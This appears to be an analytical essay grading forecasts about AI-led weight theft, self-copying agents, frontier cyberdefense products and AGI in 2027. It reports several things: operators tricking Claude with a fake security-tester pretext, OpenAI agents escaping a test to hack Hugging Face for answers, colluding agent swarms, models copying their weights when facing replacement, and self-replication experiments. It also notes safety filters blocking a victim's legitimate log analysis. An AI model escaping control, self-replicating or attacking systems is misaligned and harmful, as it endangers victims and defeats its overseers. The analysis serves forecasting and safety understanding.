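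A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs, and one at level 3 should be able to stop organized cybercriminals or a disloyal employee. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes level 5 as security that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers, whose expertise may be years ahead of anything public.

Outsiders don't know which level each lab has reached. *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, says this is "not publicly stated anywhere" and that some weights were still on researchers' own computers. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from outsiders and their own staff. But it lets them remove details that would endanger their security, so readers can learn that a lab has protections but not how well they would withstand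 a determined attacker.

The levels depend on the attacker's skill and resources, so AI also makes them harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) warns that AI agents can now do the work of entire teams of experienced hackers. A small gang with a good agent might attack like a much larger group, but the agent couldn't easily provide everything a government can, such as a spy on the lab's staff.

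### Whether the 2025 espionage campaign was AI-led

The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented example of what "AI-led" might mean. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude Code against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators deceived Claude by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests.

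Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data from a company's database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to keep. People contributed about 4% of the working time in these examples, but they made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking around to breaking in, and had the final say over which data to steal.

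A person who does those things is leading, in one sense of the word. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, describes people as in charge of the campaign, writing that "human operators used Claude Code agents" to automate their work. But the campaign comes close to meeting the standard for Claude leading a task in Anthropic's research index.

Benaich's team would probably accept a similar attack as AI-led. The team wrote in its State of AI Report essay on AI attacks and diplomacy that an "AI-orchestrated cyberattack has already happened". It credited the model with 80% to 90% of "the operation", a slightly broader claim than Anthropic's, which was about tactical work.

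That reading is reasonable for a theft of weights. A government or gang that wants a lab's model will choose the target itself, so requiring the AI to choose would exclude the most likely thieves. The AI should still have to plan and carry out most of the break-in. An attack wouldn't qualify if AI found one software flaw and people did everything else, nor would a theft by an employee who carried the weights out on a hard drive.

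It may be impossible to measure how much of the work the AI did. Anthropic could estimate Claude's share because it had records of what the attackers asked Claude to do. But it may have missed work that people did without Claude, in which case the true share was lower. If thieves ran an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have records. The victim might recognize an AI from the speed of its actions, but couldn't tell whether a person had approved them.

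Reliability was another limit in 2025. Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Models have improved greatly since then, and the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so without anyone directing them to. But the weights of a frontier model are probably much better protected than most of what those attackers reached.

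### What it means for an agent to copy itself

An agent consists of a model, its harness, its instructions and any saved notes. An instance is one running copy of the agent. Many agents use a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and is accessed over the internet. Such an agent can copy itself without access to the model's weights, by copying its harness, instructions and notes to another machine and calling the same hosted model from there.

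| What the agent copies | What the copy needs | Who could stop the copy | Fair grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, instructions and notes; the copy calls the same hosted model | An ordinary server and an account with the developer | The developer, by closing the account, or whoever controls the server | Hit |
| All of that, plus the open-weight model it runs on | A machine with suitable AI chips | Whoever controls the machine | Hit |
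| All of that, plus the stolen weights of the closed model it runs on | Probably many AI chips | Whoever controls the machines | Hit, and possibly a hit for weight theft too |
| Harness, instructions and notes, with a different model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Partial at most |

These grades assume that the agent meets the prediction's other conditions. A copy that still calls a hosted model counts because the prediction is about an agent and its "original instance", and doesn't mention weights. The developer could stop such a copy by closing one account, but someone would first have to discover it, since shutting down the original wouldn't stop it.

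A closed model could fulfill both predictions at once by hacking its own developer, copying its weights to an outside server and continuing to run there, though this would be much harder than copying a harness.

Benaich surely intended the prediction to cover only unauthorized copying, but he did not say so. Suppose someone runs an agent on a laptop, tells it to move to a rented server, and then turns off the laptop. The agent has copied itself outside its environment and kept operating after the original stopped. This is ordinary software maintenance and could easily have happened many times already. Since the prediction is in the safety category, a hit should require that either the agent's operator or the owner of the machine it moved to had not allowed the copying.

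With that condition, the agent wouldn't have to act on its own initiative. If a criminal released an agent meant to spread to other people's computers, it would count because the owners hadn't agreed. This may be the easiest way for the prediction to come true.

The copy should also have to finish a task without the original. Answering a single test message after the original stops technically counts as operating, but it is weaker evidence of a working agent.

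### Deployed agents and agents in tests

Most of the incidents of summer 2026 don't meet the prediction's requirement that the agent be "deployed". The Hugging Face attack began in an OpenAI evaluation, and Anthropic's incidents also happened during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner, Claude did have internet access, so it attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise.

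Fortune (2026) later reported on another swarm of OpenAI agents, which already had permission to use the web. The Nightingale Collective, a research group, found that these agents had been more persistent and better at finding ways to collude than it first thought. Agents cooperating through other people's websites is a serious problem, but it is different from an agent making a copy of itself that survives a shutdown.

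SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. This would exclude Anthropic's tests with its partner. The definition is a little too narrow for the prediction, though, because it would also exclude an agent that a lab uses internally for ordinary work. An agent that writes production code at OpenAI is deployed in the usual sense, even if no customer has access to it.

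If an agent escaped from a test and the escape met every other condition, the prediction would deserve a partial grade. The escape would show that an agent could do what Benaich predicted, and the machines it reached would be as real as those in any other escape.

No public report appears to show a deployed agent doing this by early December 2026.

### What researchers have found about self-copying

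RepliBench, a 2025 test suite by Black, Stickland and colleagues, divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting up the copy on a computer, and keeping it running. The five frontier models they tested could do many of the parts but posed no credible threat of copying themselves.

A year later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research reported that some open-weight models could complete the whole process in a laboratory. The models broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies of themselves, and some of those copies then did the same to other machines. The open-weight models succeeded in a minority of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in most. Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had rarely succeeded.

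Hosted models can't transfer their own weights, so Air and colleagues had Claude install a copy of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model. The result therefore doesn't show that Claude could escape from Anthropic, and under the prediction the copy of Qwen would be a different agent. The machines lacked a real company's defenses, and the researchers told the models which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is finding machines that have the right chips and are easy to break into.

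In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether such chips are necessary. They concluded that small models may be able to spread across cheap household devices, such as Android TV boxes, within months. GLM-5.2 has already completed the full process in a simplified test, and they expect small models to reach its level by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

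Critics objected that the experiments didn't show self-replication, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the setup was designed to succeed. The simulated devices accepted connections without a login, and the model directing the copying ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. The separate server matters for the prediction because shutting it down would have stopped the copying. Zhou and Freeman acknowledged both limits.

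A copy on household devices might also be too slow to do much. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran a model across 15 TV boxes at 0.39 tokens per second, or about 17 words a minute. At that speed, most useful tasks would take an agent a very long time, though it could still do harm if nobody noticed it for months.

Researchers disagree about how long a copy could stay hidden. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that a current large model spreading in secret would be easy to detect because it needs so much storage and computing power, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Air and colleagues are less confident, since large file transfers and busy AI chips are normal at companies that work with AI. Both could be right, because a frontier model running on a hijacked cluster would be much more conspicuous than a small model on one rented chip.

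These experiments measure whether a model can copy itself when asked, not whether it would try to without being told. Air and colleagues cite tests in which models tried to copy their weights elsewhere, usually after researchers gave them a reason, such as an impending replacement. They also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as the models' ability to copy themselves rose sharply between 2023 and 2025. The ability matters more for this prediction, because a criminal who wants a self-copying agent can tell it to spread.

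Some labs have given self-copying a smaller role in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a threshold for requiring stronger safeguards, then reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from its thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Both companies may keep testing for it, but they have less need to publish the results when they release a model.

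### What California and New York require labs to report

The new state laws on frontier AI don't guarantee that the public would hear about either event, mainly because most of what they treat as a "critical safety incident" involves injury or enormous damage. This table is based on the definitions in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation.

| Event involving a frontier model | Reportable in California? |
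|---|---|
| Thieves copy the weights and nobody is hurt | Usually not |
| The theft of the weights results in death or bodily injury | Yes |
| An agent copies itself, openly, and nobody is hurt | Usually not |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Yes |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | Yes |

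Under this law, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. The incident must also fit one of several descriptions, such as a cyberattack or theft by a frontier model with "no meaningful human oversight", or a model evading its developer's control.

The billion-dollar condition might make a few thefts reportable without any injury, since the law counts intangible property and a frontier model could be worth that much. But a lab that still had the original weights could argue that it hadn't lost its property. And if state hackers approved each stage, as they did in 2025, the attack would arguably have meaningful human oversight. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it would exclude a very capable model trained with less computing power.

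Both states had considered broader rules. Late amendments to SB 53 added the requirement of death or bodily injury, according to the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. According to National Law Review, the version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor first signed in December 2025 counted the theft or escape of model weights as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. That version could have covered both events Benaich predicts, even if no one was hurt.

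New York then amended the act to bring it closer to California's. As in California, a theft of weights or a loss of control now counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* says the two states define catastrophic risk in the same way. But from 1 January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

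Even a reportable incident may not become public. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, a state office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, but only with anonymized and combined information. If that report mentioned a theft of weights, it might not reveal which lab was the victim, whether the thieves got everything or how much of the attack AI had carried out. The incident reports themselves may not contain these details either. According to IRMI, an insurance publisher, New York's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" about it, and whether it involved the lab's internal use of a model.

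Financial law could require more disclosure. In 2023 the SEC began requiring listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding it was material, meaning important to investors. A theft of Gemini's weights would probably be material for Google's parent company, Alphabet. But the government can delay a disclosure for national security reasons, and the disclosure wouldn't have to explain AI's part in the attack.

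### Why silence is weak evidence

A lab may not know that someone has stolen its weights, because thieves copy the file and leave the original in place. SecurityWeek warned in 2024 that skilled attackers could do this "without anyone being aware". Anthropic's test incidents show how long a lab can overlook something in its own records. According to McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, the earliest of three break-ins by Claude happened in April 2026. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to review 141,006 test runs.

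How much silence reveals depends on how likely the event would be to become public:

chance it happened, given silence = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance of the event before anyone checks the news, and d is the chance that the public would have heard about it by the deadline if it happened. Suppose an AI-led theft of complete weights has a 5% chance of happening within the year. If the public would hear of 30% of such thefts by October 2027, no news of one lowers the estimate only to 3.6%, compared with 0.5% if the public would hear of 90%. The prediction about the most-watched game on Twitch didn't have this problem, because the ranking is public.

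Benaich will still have to grade both predictions, and he should call them misses if there is no public evidence for them. Leaving them open indefinitely would let a forecaster avoid being wrong by predicting secret events. But he should explain that nobody had established that the event happened, rather than claim that it didn't. He used similar language in his verdicts on the 2025 predictions about AI neutrality and agentic checkout. If a lab admitted in 2028 that thieves had taken its weights in mid-2027, Benaich could correct the grade openly without breaking his promise not to revise verdicts quietly.

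Unconfirmed reports make the prediction harder to grade. A hacker's boast on a forum shouldn't affect the grade, since anyone can claim to have a lab's model. Text supposedly from the model is weak evidence too, because the hacker could have got it from an ordinary account. The weights themselves would be much better evidence, since independent researchers could run them and compare the results with the official model's. A statement from the lab, a government attribution or evidence in a criminal case would also establish a theft.

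If a respected newspaper cited anonymous officials a week before the deadline, Benaich should mark the prediction open and return to it in the next edition. He shouldn't grade it a partial, because nobody would yet know whether any part of it had come true. He may be tempted to grade it a hit, since he has given a hit based on a press report before, in the case of GPT-4's training data.

A grade of "partial" would make sense if a lab confirmed that thieves had taken all the weights of a frontier model but nobody could tell how much of the theft AI had carried out. If a theft happens and becomes public, the evidence is fairly likely to look like this. A confirmed theft by October 2027 still looks unlikely, because attackers would have to succeed against one of a few well-defended companies and the theft would have to become public within months. A self-copying agent is more likely to turn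 up, since anyone can download a capable model and release it, and the owner of a hijacked machine has less reason than an AI lab to keep quiet.

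## Cyberdefense products from US AI labs

Benaich's remaining safety prediction is that US AI labs will "officially launch frontier cyberdefense products" to help others counter threats from frontier AI. A product launch is much easier to check than a theft of weights, but Anthropic and OpenAI had already announced products that fit the description when he published the list.

Benaich writes in the launch essay, "I don't see any other way around this." Its security discussion makes clear that he was thinking of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when the company couldn't get help from American models.

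### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers behind its live service, and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company didn't yet know whose agents they were.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype could hack, and had reduced their usual tendency to refuse such work. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke in to look for the answers to the test.

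Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, and first tried frontier models from commercial providers it didn't name. A model has to read the attacker's commands to reconstruct an attack, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the days it would usually take.

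Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack. This avoids refusals and keeps stolen credentials and other sensitive data in-house. The company added that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Benaich concluded that frontier labs need to make defensive capabilities "reliably available to customers protecting real systems".

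Since February, OpenAI had been offering defenders its models with fewer obstacles through *Trusted Access for Cyber*, but it added Hugging Face to the program only after the attack. Such a program is of little use in an emergency to a company that hasn't yet joined it.

### What the labs offered, and to whom

The table lists the main offerings before and after the prediction.

| Date | Offering | Who could use it |
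|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Google's Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model | Selected organizations and professionals, for research |
| October 2025 | Google's CodeMender, an agent that repairs flaws in code | Google's own researchers, who sent the patches to open-source projects |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Approved defenders |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic's Project Glasswing, with Claude Mythos Preview | Eleven partners and more than 40 other organizations |
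| 7 May 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved defenders, in a limited preview |
| By June 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code and suggests patches | Customers on the Enterprise plan |
| 22 June 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program | Security companies that build OpenAI's models into their products |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, with GPT-5.6-Cyber in Red | Approved individuals and organizations |
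| 21 August 2026 | Claude Security, now running on Mythos 5 | Customers on the Enterprise plan |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Water systems, electricity providers, local governments and other essential services |
| 6 October 2026 | Anthropic's expanded Cyber Verification Program | Approved organizations, and approved individuals for defensive work |
| **8 October 2026** | **Benaich publishes the prediction** | |
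| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers at first |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | Cybersecurity and life science organizations that apply and pass vetting |

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) first gave an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, to a small group that included Apple, Microsoft and Google, to find and fix flaws in important software. The model found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

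Claude Security reached more customers because Anthropic didn't have to vet each one. It originally ran on Opus 4.8, a public model, and CyberScoop reported that customers had used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic switched the product's scans to a much stronger model in August, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

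Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access is for organizations that carry out authorized attacks to find weaknesses, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic added Mythos 5.2 to the program in November. It is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, but with fewer restrictions on security work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists it at about a third of Mythos Preview's price.

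OpenAI also separates defensive work from authorized attacks. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends the Blue tier for most defenders, who can use it to investigate attacks, and reserves specialized models for the Red tier. In a test of requests for advanced hacking work, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with normal access and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

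By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using OpenAI's Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The $1 billion is mostly meant for organizations that could not otherwise afford such tools. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the funding as a mix of subsidized access, training and technical help.

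### Whether the prediction was already true

"US AI labs" is plural, so two labs should be enough to fulfill the prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI are also two of the three labs that Benaich places at the frontier. The result would be the same if Google's early tools were too experimental to count.

"Frontier" probably refers to the models behind the products. By that standard, Claude Security might not have qualified in June, when it ran on Opus 4.8 and Anthropic had a much stronger model, but it would have after switching to Mythos 5 in August. GPT-5.6-Cyber was built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI classed as a frontier model. OpenAI had an even stronger model, Astra, but had just delayed its release because of its hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A product shouldn't have to run on a model that its lab considers too dangerous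 to release.

The phrase "officially launch" is the best reason to doubt that the prediction was already true. Project Glasswing is a weak example because Anthropic called Mythos Preview unreleased and had no plans to make it generally available. Claude Security was still in public beta in August, and Daybreak customers needed approval. If an official launch means a finished product that anyone can buy, none of these would count.

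The prediction requires products that "help others". It would be odd to require that they be available to everyone, since labs restrict these tools because criminals could use them. Both labs had publicly announced named products, explained who could get them and supplied them to outside organizations. On a natural reading, the prediction was true by 21 August at the latest, almost seven weeks before publication.

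Benaich could reply that only new launches count, because a prediction is about the future. Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* would then satisfy it, and both arrived within five weeks. A strict grader might call them upgrades to existing programs, but the two labs have announced something new for defenders almost every month and will very likely announce more before October 2027.

The prediction would be much harder to fulfill if it required the reliable availability that Benaich asked for in the essay. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but it warns that Red Team decisions are taking longer because of high demand. The attack on Hugging Face spread through several systems over a single weekend, so a company that applied during a similar attack might get an answer after the damage was done. Anthropic also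 says that even approved users may have some legitimate requests blocked.

### Whether defenders should get the strongest models

Defenders often need an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious. But a model that can write exploits for defenders can also write them for criminals. GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 of the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities it reproduced, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity and started fixing soon after OpenAI reported them. OpenAI gives the model its top risk rating for cybersecurity.

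Supporters of access argue that attackers will get such models anyway. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) notes that security teams have long attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and criticizes AI developers for avoiding offensive skills altogether. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*. Anthropic argues that early access gives defenders a chance to fix flaws before then.

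A head start helps defenders less if they can't keep up with the flaws the models find. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes verifying, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. CyberScoop cites a report in which three security organizations concluded that companies were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Funding people to write and install patches may therefore matter as much as a better model.

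Vetting customers can't remove the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misalignment as well as misuse. The Hugging Face attack is a clear example of misalignment, since no criminal had obtained the models. A bank that gives a similar model to a trustworthy security team could have the same problem, so it also needs to isolate and monitor the model. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use an automatic reviewer that can block an agent's riskiest actions.

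Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in security, and that AI companies now help decide who gets it. Governments can also restrict access. After the US export directive in June made Mythos 5 unavailable, Anthropic initially restored it only for a set of US organizations. A foreign hospital or utility that relied on the model would have had to wait. This supports Hugging Face's advice to keep a model of one's own, even a weaker one.

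Anthropic's compromise is to give customers the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model toward harmful work. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less chance to do that. This works well for routine scanning, but it wouldn't have solved Hugging Face's problem, because Claude Security scans code for flaws, while Hugging Face had to find out what an attacker's thousands of actions had done.

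There is a strong case for broad access for that kind of investigation, because the attacker already knows which commands it used and helping the victim understand them gives away little. Helping customers write new exploits is far more dangerous, so it makes sense for labs to demand more proof from those who want that help. Both labs' tiers roughly follow this division, although neither lab had made the division this clear before the attack on Hugging Face.

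### What a hit would show

Benaich will almost certainly grade this prediction a hit, and the State of AI Report has disregarded an event's timing before. In October 2023 he predicted that an AI-generated song would enter the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024. The report's scorecard lists that as a hit because "Heart on My Sleeve" "already did this", though the song came out in April 2023, six months before the prediction.

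A correct prediction is strong evidence of skill only if a good forecaster was much more likely to get it right than a bad one. Suppose a good forecaster is right about predictions as easy as this one 99% of the time, and a bad one 97% of the time. If this prediction comes true, a reader who thought Benaich was equally likely to be either should raise the chance that he is good from 50% to 50.5%. For a harder prediction, which a good forecaster had a 30% chance of getting right and a bad one 10%, that chance would rise to 75%.

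The hit rate counts both hits equally. If two of the other eight new predictions come true, the strict hit rate will be 25% without the cyberdefense prediction and 33% with it counted as a hit. The rate without it is a better measure of how well Benaich forecasts.

He could have made a less certain prediction, that a company under attack would be able to get a leading US model to analyze its logs within 24 hours without having applied beforehand. Most of the evidence would come from the labs' access rules and victims' accounts. Anthropic's two-day target is too slow, so the prediction could come true at Anthropic only if the company changed its rules.

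## AGI in 2027

The last of the nine predictions reads, in full, "AGI 2027." It doesn't specify what a system would have to do to count as AGI or who would judge it. The launch essay doesn't discuss the prediction. According to Lee, a page of explanations on the report's website gives a single reason, that AI is advancing so fast that the publisher expects AGI in 2027.

Plenty of evidence shows that AI is advancing quickly. Benaich notes in the essay that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by late summer. Lee accepts that progress is fast but finds no argument connecting the speed to AGI.

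The essay comes closest to such an argument when Benaich calls frontier models "spiky", meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others. He expects "many of today's weaknesses to be learned away" as models and the software around them improve together. If all the important weaknesses disappeared, the models would have general ability. But Benaich doesn't say when this might happen, and he acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that AI can keep improving itself without people.

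### Whether anyone can grade it

Lee objects that in a year some people will claim AGI has arrived and others will claim it is far away, and nobody will be able to prove either side wrong. Readers would then learn nothing from the prediction, whichever grade it got. It also breaks Benaich's own rules for wording predictions.

Lee also offers two replies on Benaich's behalf. One is that the line may be a declaration rather than a measurement, since the 2027 edition will be the report's tenth. A declaration would be harmless in an essay, but the State of AI Report scorecard lists "AGI 2027" as an open forecast alongside the other eight, so its grade will count toward the hit rate.

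The other reply is that experts don't agree on what AGI is, so choosing a definition largely decides the answer. AGI may be decades away under a strict definition but is already here under a loose one. Lee thinks leaving the definition out could therefore be more honest.

The premise is right, but it better supports choosing a definition early. Otherwise Benaich will have to choose one in October 2027, when he will know which definitions the best models meet. Choosing fairly at that point would be difficult for anyone, and more so for Benaich because he invests in AI companies.

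The predicted year narrows the possible definitions of AGI a little. Benaich would have had no reason to predict AGI for 2027 if he thought it already existed when he published the list in October 2026, so his definition shouldn't be one that models had already met. That excludes the loosest definitions, such as a system that answers most written questions in most school subjects as well as a typical adult. Almost everyone would once have considered such a system generally intelligent, but systems like this are now ordinary products.

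### Definitions applied to the systems of December 2026

Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term AGI was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has drifted since. Published definitions now differ in whether they measure work, money or mental abilities, and in the level of performance they require.

One of the most exact comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

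- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

The cost limit is generous. If a day of a professional's work costs $800, the system could cost $4,000 for the same work. The requirement set by the word "every" is much harder to meet, because a system that outperformed excellent lawyers, accountants and programmers would still fail if its film editing were mediocre.

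Today's systems don't meet this definition. In the banking test described earlier, the best models normally solved about a quarter of the tasks. The test was deliberately hard, so it doesn't show that the models would fail at three quarters of a real bank employee's work. But AI falls short of AGI if it is clearly worse than a very good professional in even one occupation, and it is probably clearly worse in many.

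Even the institute isn't entirely consistent in how it defines AGI. A footnote to the same post describes it as a system that outperforms the best human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher bar for quality than the 90th percentile but allows a system to fail completely in a few occupations, so a model could meet one definition and not the other.

FutureSearch uses a looser definition, under which most purely cognitive labor is "automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans". AI is already faster and cheaper than people at a great many tasks, so the argument is mostly about quality. The case that AI does better work than people is strong for programming and much weaker for work where mistakes are hard to detect, such as advising a client or managing a project. In December 2026, AI probably does not yet meet this definition, but a reasonable person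 could disagree, because nobody has a complete list of cognitive labor to check.

The word "automatable" also matters because it refers to what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it, while definitions based on economic output depend on actual use. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft had a 2023 agreement that tied AGI to systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. The $105 billion in Benaich's essay is close to that number, but it is the combined annualized revenue of two companies, not profit. It is also only about 0.1% of the world's annual output.

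A long-running Stanford study of AI concluded in November that AI "is not yet paying its way" (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Use is also uneven. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents at large organizations said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22% (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

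AI fails an output test today, but that doesn't settle how capable it is. Companies need years to reorganize around a new technology, and Benaich thinks much of the difference in how much people get out of AI is a "human skill issue". An output definition would therefore put AGI later than an ability definition would for the same model.

A definition of AGI based on cognitive tests does not depend on how widely AI is adopted. The AI researchers Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, with many colleagues, proposed one in October 2025 that compares an AI system with a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, vision and memory, and gives each a tenth of the total score. GPT-5, then one of the best models, scored a little under 60%. It got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories.

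On that scale, a model that already had full marks for mathematics would gain no points by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Newer models would surely score higher than GPT-5 overall, but the forgetting seen in the continual learning experiments suggests that memory is still a weakness compared with a well-educated adult, who would normally remember a new colleague's instructions the following week.

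| Standard for AGI | Met in December 2026? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers most written questions in most school subjects as well as a typical adult | Yes | Little, since ordinary chatbots do this |
| Most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed and cost | Probably not, but debatable | Quality in work that is hard to check |
| All ten cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | Not yet | Long-term memory |
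| About $100 billion in profits | No | Adoption and costs as well as ability |
| Beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | The occupation where AI is weakest |

If Benaich had to grade the prediction today, he could defend a hit, a partial or a miss by picking the right row.

### What the expert panel forecasts

In the institute's survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert put AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster put it in 2047. Both estimates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, a condition that headlines tend to omit. Before estimating the year, the panelists gave that condition a median probability of 80%.

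A median of 2050 therefore doesn't mean that experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050. The unconditional chance is roughly:

80% × 50% = 40%

The experts' conditional forecast gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, which the same calculation lowers to 20% and 60%. The chance would reach 50% between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the calculation multiplies medians from two separate questions, but they show that the panel is even more skeptical of AGI in 2027 than the date suggests.

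The panel has already underestimated the pace of progress on at least one related measure. METR estimates the length of the software tasks an AI model can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey began, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

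The median expert also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. If task length doubled every four months, as one well-known forecaster estimated in April, AI would reach eight hours in about five and a half months rather than almost four years.

### What the AI Futures Project forecasts

That forecaster is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The group forecasts milestones in AI development rather than AGI as the institute defines it.

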